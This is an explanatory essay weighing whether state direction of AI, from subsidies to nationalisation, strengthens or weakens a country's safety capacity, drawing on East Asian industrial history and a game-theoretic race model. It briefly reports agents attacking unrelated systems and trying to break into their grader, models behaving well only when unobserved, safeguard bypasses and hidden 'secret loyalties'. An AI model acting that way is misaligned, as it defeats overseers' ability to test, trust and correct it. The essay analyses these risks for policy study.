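# Whether State-Directed AI Industrial Policy Strengthens or Weakens Safety Capacity

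## What state direction and safety capacity mean

Industrial policy is government action to build up chosen industries or technologies through subsidy, credit, protection, procurement or planning. Governments have used it for steel, ships, cars and computer chips, and over the past decade they have applied it to artificial intelligence. Japan and South Korea both announced national AI strategies in 2019, and China includes computing power and AI risk management in its five-year plans. The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of critical essays, counts both regulation and spending as AI industrial policy, and observes that governments at present use it largely to promote national prowess. But citizens would look to the same governments for protection if an AI system proved dangerous. Economic historians of East Asia have long asked whether steering an industry makes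 a government better or worse at protecting the public from its dangers, but the question is fairly new in AI.

### The developmental state

A developmental state makes industrial growth its first aim and steers private firms toward it through a capable bureaucracy. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson drew the idea from Japan in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982). He argued that every state intervenes in its economy, if only to keep factories safe or break up monopolies, but that Japan intervened for a different purpose. A regulatory state such as the United States sets the rules of competition and leaves open which industries will result. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) decided which industries the country ought to have and then worked to develop them. Johnson thought MITI's real American counterpart was the Department of Defense, since it too starts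 from a strategic goal. His comparison remains relevant because the Pentagon has become prominent in disputes over AI.

*Governing the Market* (Wade, 1990) summarises Johnson's model in five features: growth and competitiveness come before welfare; the state respects private property; an elite bureaucracy under a lead agency guides the market; officials consult business constantly; and politicians mostly give the bureaucrats room to work. Wade, who studied Taiwan, found this thin as a theory because most of the features would also fit a government that merely helped the market along. He proposed a "governed market" theory instead. He argued that fast growth came from very high investment, from more investment in certain key industries than private investors would have chosen, and from exposure to foreign competition. Government policies, including control of the financial system and the spreading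 of risk, helped to produce that pattern, and a particular organisation of the state made those policies possible. Economists who credit free markets reject the claim that government policies helped to produce the pattern. Wade quotes Milton and Rose Friedman, who put Taiwan, South Korea and Japan among the countries thriving on private markets.

In her work on South Korea, the economist Alice Amsden emphasised what the government required of firms in return for its money. *East Asia's Challenge* (The American Prospect, 1990) summarises her argument. The South Korean state had nationalised the banks, and the cost of capital depended on the borrower. Unofficial lenders charged 15 to 20 per cent a year after inflation, important borrowers paid the commercial banks about a quarter of that, and the most favoured firms in targeted industries got foreign loans at negative real rates. In Amsden's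 account, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan differed from the many other governments that provided cheap capital because they attached performance standards to it and generally punished firms that fell short.

The main standard was exports. Under Park Chung Hee, who took power in South Korea in a 1961 coup, firms had to report their exports to the government every month, according to the Lowy Institute's *Interview How Asia Works Part II*. In this system, called export discipline, state support depends on success in foreign markets, where buyers can reject poor goods.

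The Japanese car industry shows how a ministry could use such tools. In 1952 MITI restricted foreign investment in passenger-car making and encouraged Japanese firms to license foreign technology instead. Nissan licensed from Austin, Isuzu from Hillman and Hino from Renault. The government also rationed the foreign currency needed to import cars, and in 1954 it cut that ration so far that imports fell sharply. Under a new machinery law in 1956, MITI drew up plans for investment and cost reduction in car parts and other machinery. Firms in the designated trades could borrow cheaply from the state's Japan Development Bank and write off new equipment faster against tax. Import quotas on cars lasted until October 1965, when Japan was already exporting cars.

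MITI also wanted to consolidate the carmakers into a few groups. A bill that would have helped it do so went before parliament in 1963, but failed without the support of the finance ministry, the financial world and the largest opposition party. The ministry could grant or refuse a great deal, but the carmakers were private companies that continued to compete with one another.

There are two reasons for caution in applying the model to AI. First, it describes a particular period. Wade's references to Japan mostly stop at 1973, and Noble (2025), in *Japan's New Industrial Policy*, describes steady liberalisation from the 1980s, with industrial policy surviving in a new role supporting economic security. Second, it describes countries that grew by borrowing technology, as Amsden stressed. Officials in a country that is catching up can look abroad to see what a good steel mill or a safe boiler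 is like. A government directing the world's most advanced AI has no such example to copy, although one whose companies trail the leaders still does, at least in part.

### Degrees of state direction

State direction means government steering of a technology, to any degree. In AI, much of the argument about it concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

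The mildest degree of state direction is subsidy, where the government pays part of the cost and the firm largely decides what to build. South Korea's $22.6 billion support package combines public investment, loans, tax incentives and risk-sharing, according to *From strategic upgrading to sovereign AI* (Buzna, 2026).

With planning and steering, the government picks directions and gives private firms strong reasons to follow. China is the clearest current case. In *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026), Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant and former US official, describes how the Chinese state shapes AI companies through procurement, computing power, standards and model registration without taking them over. He expects Beijing to prefer this approach for as long as it works, because a seized laboratory might lose its best researchers and fall behind.

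Control over release is narrower but in one respect more forceful. The government decides whether, when or to whom a private developer may supply a finished model. In June 2026, for example, the United States had the AI company Anthropic temporarily restrict access to its model Fable 5, on the ground that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards.

The most state-directed form is a single national project, in which one government-controlled body does all of a country's most advanced AI development. No country has one yet, though a draft bill from US Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", which Triolo reads as a sign of contingency planning rather than an immediate plan.

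Countries need not pass through these degrees in order, and they can combine them. The United States reached control over release even though it plans its AI companies' work far less than China does. South Korea subsidises private firms and is also building a state-owned national computing centre.

### Why "nationalisation" is too coarse a word

In public debate in 2026, "nationalisation" has been used for most of this range. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) applies it to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for public ownership of half the stock of the major AI companies, held in a sovereign wealth fund. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) apply it to the companies themselves, and complain that market incentives captured laboratories whose founders had set out to protect the public (this Sanders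 is Nathan, not the senator). For Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, nationalisation begins much earlier, with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts and export controls. If that is right, South Korea's loans and an outright seizure are both stages of nationalisation, and a reader can no longer tell from the term who is in control.

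Triolo suggests asking instead about custody, access, release authority and ultimate decision rights. Custody concerns who holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers could run the model. Access covers who may use the model and on what terms. Release authority is the power to release a model or withhold it, and decision rights determine who has the final say when the developer and the government disagree about a use.

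State ownership of companies and state control over AI models do not always go together. Anthropic's Claude models were already in use in classified government systems when the company and the Pentagon clashed in early 2026 over two uses that Anthropic would not allow, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was about who had the final say over the models' use, not about ownership. When Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release, the company itself limited access to selected technology firms and organisations responsible for critical software. In the Fable 5 case, officials exercised release authority over a company that the state did not own. The US government owns a stake in the chipmaker Intel, but that stake gives it no say over any of these models.

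These distinctions matter more for safety than who owns the developer. A government could take custody of a model but learn nothing about its faults because it has no one who knows how to test it. It could also hold release authority without access to the model, and would then have to rely on the developer's word when deciding.

### Five parts of safety capacity

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. Oversight is the ability of people outside a development team to inspect, test, restrict or stop an AI system. A country without oversight might have well-behaved models for now, but its institutions would have no way to find out if that changed. An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for doing so. The American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation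 and works with companies on voluntary evaluations.

Safety capacity is a country's ability to find and correct dangerous faults. It has five parts, and each leaves evidence that an outsider can look for.

Safety capacity includes the ability to find faults. This requires engineers who understand the technology, enough of them outside the team that built it, and tests that detect dangerous behaviour as well as poor performance. Assessing this ability means checking who employs the testers and whether they see a product before the public does.

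Spending on AI is a poor guide to spending on safety. According to Buzna, Japan's $65 billion stimulus package of 2024 went to data centres, supercomputers and chip manufacturing. It would be more useful to compare the safety budget with the promotion budget, and to check whether safety funding continues in a year when the industry misses its targets.

**Reports of failure.** The first person to notice a fault is often a worker, a customer or a neighbour, who needs a way to tell someone with power without being punished for it. Political structure affects whether such a way exists. Wade classes South Korea and Taiwan in their growth years as authoritarian and corporatist, meaning that the state chartered a small number of interest groups, gave each the sole right to represent its members, and monitored them to discourage "narrow" demands. This arrangement makes cooperation easier, but it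 could also filter out complaints that later prove important, although Wade does not pursue that point.

**Authority to stop.** Finding a fault does little for safety if nobody has the authority to act on it. In the AI Now Institute collection, Matt Davies saw promise in Britain's AI Safety Institute as a way of building expertise inside government, but warned that it risked "becoming the provider of voluntary services to large incumbent companies". Such an institute can have excellent testers and still depend on the developer's consent. Legal authority may also go unused, so past refusals and shutdowns are better evidence than the text of a law.

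**Correction afterwards** runs from noticing a fault, through reporting and admitting it, to changing the product, the rule or the organisation. Stopping a product is only part of this process. The measure is the number of months or years between the first credible warning and a lasting change. A government that halts a model for three weeks and then lets it return unaltered has shown little more than that it can stop a product.

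The parts of safety capacity are poor substitutes for one another. Extra money for testing does little if the testers' findings go to an official whose career depends on the launch. That risk is greatest when one ministry must both expand an industry and police its safety, which is called a promoter-regulator conflict. One proposed solution is "embedded autonomy", the sociologist Peter Evans's term for a bureaucracy close enough to firms to know them and independent enough to discipline them.

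### Faults that buyers notice and harms that they do not

It also matters who suffers when a product goes wrong. A buyer discovers a bad gearbox within weeks, complains, and buys another make next time. Export discipline works on such faults. By Amsden's account, it worked well in South Korea, where export targets forced firms to raise quality and productivity. In her factory research, she judged performance by measures such as reject rates and wasted material. Yet the same American Prospect article includes "pollution is extreme" in a list of the model's failings. Foreign customers who inspect a shipment of steel have no reason to check whether the mill pollutes the river beside it.

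Johnson saw the same weakness in Japan and thought it was inherent in a state organised around one national goal, because such a state has trouble responding to damage that lies outside the goal. Japan kept up its high-speed growth long after serious environmental harm was common knowledge. He added that once such a state changes its priorities, it commonly acts more effectively than a regulatory state, citing the two countries' handling of pollution in the 1970s. Organising around a single goal may therefore both delay the state's response and make it more effective once it begins.

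AI products have both kinds of fault, those that drive customers away and those that don't. A coding assistant that writes broken programs will lose customers even without regulation. A model that helps someone break into a hospital's computers does what its user wants, and the harm falls on a hospital that isn't its customer. Misalignment can be either kind of fault. Users quickly notice when a model ignores instructions, but a model that behaves well only while someone is watching could satisfy every buyer, at home and abroad, for years.

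## The case that state direction strengthens safety

Customers cannot punish a fault they never see, so someone else has to look for it and pay for the search. Several writers on AI think government should do this, and most of them have more than subsidies in mind. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

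Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the United States would have some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily and to have a relationship with the government like Boeing's with the Pentagon. Researchers would not necessarily become government employees. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a partnership between the US government, its allies and the companies. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), report the arguments for centralising but tentatively conclude that it would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power. According to Cassel, in *Sam Altman wonders*, the head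 of OpenAI has said that AGI might be better as a government project, though he may not think such a project likely.

Those who think state direction strengthens safety offer five arguments. A government could reduce the number of competitors, and with it the pressure to cut corners on safety. It could pay for safety work that benefits everyone but earns no firm a profit. It could order a halt, protect models from foreign spies, and make decisions with an authority that no company has.

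### Fewer competitors, fewer cut corners

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom on safety, and writes that such a race makes AI's risks more acute. Belfield adds that companies have another reason to release products quickly because their cash is finite.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument mathematically. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is given a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

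A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so it doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The maximum µ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, ability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

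Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position, choose the same *s* and win with probability 1/*n*. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, because its own victory is worth *s* on average and a rival's is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/µ. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing its choice alone, when the gain equals the cost:

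*s* = µ/(*en*)

If µ is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

When µ and *e* both equal 1 and there are two teams, each chooses a safety level of one half and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses one fifth and the risk is 80 per cent. A lone team wins whatever it does, so it has no reason to skimp on safety and the risk is zero.

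Halving the enmity between teams (*e*) reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the number of teams (*n*), because the formula contains *e* and *n* only as a product. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, and the risk with five teams falls to 60 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and sharing technology, as well as encouraging groups to merge.

They then change what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams gamble and the strong ones are more careful. If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At that level the runner-up doesn't find it worth taking the extra risk needed to overtake. With µ and *e* still at 1, the risks of disaster are:

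| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Ignorance of capability is always safest in the model, since learning that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to hurry. Learning how a rival's system failed gives it no such reason, so the result is not a reason to avoid sharing failure reports.

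More teams mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Extra teams can then reduce the risk. With µ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the formula gives a risk of 3 per cent for two teams and about 1.3 per cent for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

### What the model takes for granted

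Teams in the model know exactly how much safety they are choosing and can choose complete safety, but real developers can do neither. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. He adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company. The developers do not seem to have chosen these levels of safety.

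In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If he is right, even a careful single project would start with a risk it couldn't remove. A merger would reduce only the risk that comes from haste, though it might also give researchers time to work on the rest.

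The cost of safety also affects how much merging teams would help. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety legislation would add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training a model. American developers who could have trained a model ten times the size of China's best could still train one about 9.8 times the size. If safety is that cheap, µ is large, several competing teams would all be fairly careful, and merging them would achieve little. But the estimate covers the rules that campaigners were asking for, and a long halt would cost far more. The case for merging therefore depends partly on whether testing and reporting are enough or developers will have to stop and wait.

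The model may also make private companies look safer than they are. Its teams lose everything in a disaster, whereas a company's shareholders can lose only what they invested, and other people bear the rest of the harm. A private monopoly might therefore take more risks than the model's lone team, even with no rival to beat. That is a reason to prefer a public project to a merger of private firms.

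### The rival abroad

Merging American companies would still leave a race with China. With four American teams and one Chinese team, and µ and *e* at 1, the risk is 80 per cent. Merging the American teams lowers it to 50 per cent, which is a large improvement but still far from safe. The model probably overstates this benefit, because it gives every pair of teams the same enmity. American companies presumably mind losing to one another less than their government would mind losing to China, so a merger would end the milder rivalries and leave the strongest one. As a rough illustration, going from five teams with enmity of 0.5 to two teams with enmity of 1 lowers the risk only from 60 to 50 per cent.

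Supporters of a national project reply that pooling all the chips and researchers might let the United States move further ahead and then slow down when the work becomes dangerous. Hadshar and Davidson note that speeding up American development could reduce racing in this way. In the version of the model in which everyone's capability is known, a leader that is further ahead also chooses more safety. With *e* at 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one that is 0.8 ahead chooses 0.8.

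In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner says he thinks a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for getting safety right, while a lead of one to two months would leave none. William MacAskill sketches a project run by a coalition of countries in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, and thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. He expects that AI systems will by then be able to do safety research themselves, so a month of delay would yield far more work than it does now.

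However, the lead looks short. Schneier and Sanders, who proposed nationalising failing AI companies, wrote in August 2026 that open-source and Chinese competitors were only a few months behind the leading laboratories. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, and so will probably require an agreement with China. On either estimate, a merger would have to lengthen the lead considerably.

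A central project might not lengthen the lead over China at all. Hadshar and Davidson expect such a project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive, which could cancel the gain from pooled chips even before China reacted. They also point out that a government that centralised AI development to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, however large its lead.

### Slowing the companies without merging them

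Regulation could reduce racing between American companies without a merger, as Hadshar and Davidson argue. In the model, a rule that held every domestic team to the same high level of safety would lower all their scores equally and leave their order unchanged, but a foreign team outside the rule would gain on them all.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law along these lines. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside each company with roughly an employee's access. It would also impose a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable new model to help build its successors.

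Lifland and his colleagues estimate that such a waiting period, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. They estimate that Anthropic's voluntary six-week delay in training its next model would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. These figures are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that what a rule applies to matters more than how long a pause it imposes.

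AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours limiting risk directly. Outside assessors would judge whether each company meets a standard such as less than 1 per cent existential risk per month. The group concedes that this would need more preparation and might be hard to do competently.

Aschenbrenner thinks regulation could work if AI developed slowly, but he expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Officials might then have only days to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because of ambiguous alignment tests, just as spies reported that China had stolen the current model. He compares the task to fighting a war and wants a chain of command for it, though he admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent. Hadshar and Davidson list the difficulty of good regulation among the ways they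 could be wrong. The disagreement is largely about speed, because regulators may not have time to learn if the dangerous period lasts months rather than years.

### Safety work that earns no profit

Some safety research is a public good: people benefit from it whether or not they paid for it. A company that develops and publishes a reliable test for deceptive models pays the whole cost, while its competitors can use the test for free. The company also has too little reason to prevent harm to strangers. Belfield argues that companies, unlike a national or allied project, need not consider the risks they impose on others.

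In Aschenbrenner's hypothetical example, proper precautions against theft would slow a laboratory's research by 10 per cent. No laboratory wants to take them alone and fall behind the others. But the country would be better off if every laboratory took them, because progress at 90 per cent of full speed is worth more than faster progress that a foreign government promptly steals.

Schneier and Sanders argue that companies are wasting resources by competing to train ever larger models, partly to impress investors. They argue that a public laboratory could limit training according to its cost and benefit to the public. However, a government might not spend the savings on safety.

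Amodei thinks competition can also push companies towards safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Hadshar and Davidson say companies may also scrutinise a competitor's systems or publish safety work to look more responsible, and may build safer products if consumers want them and can tell the difference. MacAskill has grown less sure of his own project, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment than he once did.

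These pressures are probably real, but Amodei's evidence for their strength is his own experience, and he runs the company whose strategy they justify. They are also weakest for faults that customers can't detect. So there is a good case for public funding, but the state doesn't have to own the developer to provide it, since a government can also pay for safety research through grants or an AI safety institute.

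### The power to order a halt

A government can bind all AI companies at once. A company that stops work alone leaves its competitors free to carry on, and one that agrees with them to slow down together may run into legal trouble. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's CEO wanted the government to have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments. By November he wanted that power to cover training and internal use as well, subject to a well-defined process that would prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Covering internal use matters because a developer can use a dangerous model in its own research long before releasing it to the public. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with giving government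 this power but supports it, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

An order to stop would be simpler with a single project, because it would apply to only one organisation. MacAskill also proposes ways to enforce such an order. Member countries would ban large training runs outside the project, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in its data centres.

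Yet a government doesn't need one centralized project to halt a private company's model, as the Fable 5 case showed. This argument supports giving the government legal authority over all developers and enough access to know when to use it.

### Protecting the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. A theft would also shrink the lead that was supposed to provide time for precautions. Aschenbrenner's greatest fear is that China will steal a model capable of automating AI research, and that the United States and China would then both rush ahead and skip precautions.

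The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defines five levels of security for model weights. According to Belfield, no company in 2024 had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee. Stopping a determined state requires the fourth or fifth. Gladstone AI, a consultancy, judged in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. War on the Rocks (2025) cited the same report's estimate that an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre.

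Governments can protect AI secrets in ways that companies cannot. They can vet staff intrusively, imprison people who leak secrets, guard buildings with soldiers and use what their spies know about breaking in. Belfield notes that an American company might break discrimination law if it refused to hire foreigners, unless the government required it to. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably steal AGI weights even after a private crash programme, and that only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10 per cent.

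Such protection has drawbacks for safety as well as for speed. Belfield expects strict security to make it harder to recruit and keep researchers. He also notes that Cold War secrecy fed false alarms, such as the American belief in a "missile gap", because too few people could check the facts. Governments also can't reliably protect secrets. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government.

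A single project would give spies fewer systems to attack and would have more money to defend them. Hadshar and Davidson reply that it would also be a more tempting target and might have just as many employees and buildings to protect. They see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several companies, or require them to secure themselves, though they say they aren't experts. The question isn't settled, but the case for state help against state spies is strong, and much stronger than the case for merging companies to improve security.

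### Legitimacy and the allied partnership

Many people object to company heads making decisions of this size, even wise ones. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in command of the nuclear arsenal. He trusts the courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders, which have long restrained American governments. He says the special governance arrangements of AI companies collapsed the first time they were tested.

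Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a similar objection to Amodei's proposals. He agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous, but he observes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Public regulation would answer that objection just as well as public ownership. Legitimacy also affects safety in practice, because companies and voters are more likely to accept an expensive halt if they believe that whoever orders it has the right to do so.

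Belfield doubts that one country has enough legitimacy either, because its decisions could affect everyone else. He proposes a partnership between the United States, allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and the leading AI and chip companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft, allies share the cost and the United States leads. He acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

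The partnership would begin with a pilot. Its members would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a computing cluster in the United States and train one frontier model, with risk assessments and tests throughout. If the pilot went well, they would build larger clusters and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects, perhaps by becoming the only customer allowed to buy the best chips. Finally, they might use the project to reach agreements with adversaries, showing them redacted test results as reassurance.

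Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He ranks the private project first for feasibility but last for legitimacy, security and safety. The national project comes first for security but last for peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resistance to misuse. The allied project comes second for security, last for feasibility and first for the other five qualities. These rankings are Belfield's own judgments, which he offers as a contribution to the debate.

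Belfield expects allies to make the project safer because it would have to explain its decisions to them. The wartime Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, hid its spending from Congress and even from the vice-president. Allies who were paying for an AI project would want to see evidence before a risky decision, and they could withdraw if they didn't get it. But Belfield expects the United States to make the final decisions and merely notify or consult the others. Their influence would then rest on the threat to leave, which would carry weight because the best chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. MacAskill would give the allies more formal power. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, but deploying a model would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding countries.

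## The case that state direction weakens safety

Critics doubt that a government in charge of AI would want to hear about dangerous faults or act on them, though plans for a national or allied project assume both. They think rivalry with another country, the usual reason for taking charge, would make a government slower to look for faults and more reluctant to stop when it found one.

### How a national project could ignore a warning

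Suppose a government has gathered its best AI researchers into one project to beat a rival. A tester finds that the newest model obeys its rules in tests but breaks them when it seems to be unobserved. This fault is realistic, because frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The sensible response might be to stop for several months and find out why the model does this.

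The project's leaders would have to request that pause from politicians who had justified the project by the need for speed. Governments already treat proposals to slow down as help for the other side. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after Amodei had called for coordinated restraint, Chinese state media described the idea as a "Cold War playbook" and President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Trump and Xi Jinping met that month and agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow down.

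Fear of losing can also make a known danger look acceptable. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind.

Safety warnings may never reach politicians who judge the project's managers by whether the next model arrives on time, because bad news then counts against everyone who passes it up. For example, a tester writes that the model breaks its rules, the team leader reports some anomalies, and the minister hears that testing is nearly complete. This can happen even if every official sincerely expects to fix the problem before launch.

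With a private product, a cautious customer or an independent regulator might still catch the fault. Here the government owns the model, wants it for the army and the intelligence services, and decides whether it is safe enough. Its interest as a customer adds to the conflict between promoting the model and regulating it. An agency that rejected the model would delay its own government's military plans and admit that the government had spent public money on something unsafe.

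Outsiders are the remaining check on the project, but there are fewer of them. Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought observe that merging AI projects leaves fewer people with both the expertise to expose malpractice and a reason to do so. They think it would also be easier to give a model a "secret loyalty", meaning a hidden tendency to serve a particular person or group, without anyone noticing. Secrecy also shuts out journalists and academics. The threat of prison may deter employees from telling a newspaper about a safety fault as well as from selling the model's weights to a foreign spy.

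Nobody has yet seen this whole sequence happen in AI. It is much less likely under milder forms of state direction, such as subsidies, because a subsidized company still has competitors, paying customers and a regulator that doesn't own it.

### Lower standards in the name of national security

Officials who know about a fault can still decide it doesn't matter enough to delay the programme. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an arms race with China is already lowering the standards for American military AI.

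Safety engineers use risk thresholds, levels of risk above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped pioneer the method. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Engineers also grade protective systems by how often they fail when needed. Systems in the lowest of the four standard grades fail 1 to 10 times in every 100 demands, and those in the highest fail 1 to 10 times in every 100,000.

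Khlaaf and West complain that AI developers make safety commitments that buyers can't check. A developer may promise to show that its model won't cause a large-scale catastrophe without defining a catastrophe or giving a probability. Developers also tend to test a model's general abilities, whereas aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design for particular conditions. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence. In Khlaaf and West's account, it took the general approach too, and its work ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Companies also keep their models' workings secret and the armed forces classify how they use them, which makes independent scrutiny harder.

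Starr thought that engineers should estimate risks and that the public, through its institutions, should decide which to accept. He believed that autocracies and armed forces give too much weight to preserving the regime and too little to harm to individuals. Khlaaf and West see American policy moving in that direction. They cite Vice-President JD Vance, who dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and said that building power plants and chip factories would decide who wins in AI.

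However, their paper only partly supports the case against state direction. They mainly blame AI companies and AI safety organisations, which they accuse of replacing established engineering methods with vague substitutes. They fault the government for letting developers choose the thresholds, but a more assertive government might have chosen stricter ones. Starr also developed his methods during the nuclear arms race, so rivalry doesn't always lower standards. Their paper is more convincing on the narrower point that once officials treat the speed of AI adoption as a measure of national strength, they see any test that slows adoption as a loss to the country.

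### Drexel and Kelley on China's record

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, apply the argument about hidden bad news to China in their *Foreign Affairs* article "China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe" (2023). They contend that the danger of AI accidents is greater there than anywhere else.

They call their explanation "disaster amnesia". In the United States, they argue, news of an accident alarms the public and leads to stricter rules. The Chinese Communist Party suppresses such news to protect itself from criticism, so the public stays optimistic about technology, businesses take risks, and nobody can force the government to learn from accidents. They cite a 2022 survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35 per cent of Americans. They add that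 a country trying to overtake the leader tends to accept more risk. When an accident happens, officials hide it from their superiors to save their careers, and the delay makes it worse.

These are the main cases they rely on:

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| Officials hid or delayed bad news | Famine during the Great Leap Forward, 1959–61 (about 30 million deaths); radiation from nuclear tests, 1964–96 (nearly 200,000 early deaths); HIV from contaminated blood in the 1990s (at least a million infections); SARS from 2002 (774 deaths worldwide); the first weeks of COVID-19 |
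| Public scandals led to little lasting reform | Toxic toothpaste, 2007; poisoned infant formula, 2008; the Wenzhou train crash, 2011 |
| Ambition outran precaution | A rocket that hit a Chinese town, 1996; the first gene-edited babies, 2018; crumbling Chinese-built dams, housing and schools abroad |
| The policy itself did the harm | The one-child policy from 1979 |
| A comparable disaster in another authoritarian state | Chernobyl, 1986 |

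The epidemics are the best evidence on this list, because in each one someone noticed the problem early. Local officials suppressed reports of HIV in the blood supply for years, and many of them were later promoted. After SARS, the government spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent another cover-up. But China did not acknowledge that COVID-19 spread between people until 20 January 2020, weeks after the first recorded case in December 2019. By then, seven million people had left Wuhan. If the spending failed to change how officials handled bad news, their incentives were probably to blame.

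Other cases fit less well. The one-child policy was a deliberate choice, not an accident. He Jiankui edited the babies' genes in secret, and the authorities imprisoned him after an international outcry. His case suggests weak supervision of an ambitious researcher, which can happen without any state programme.

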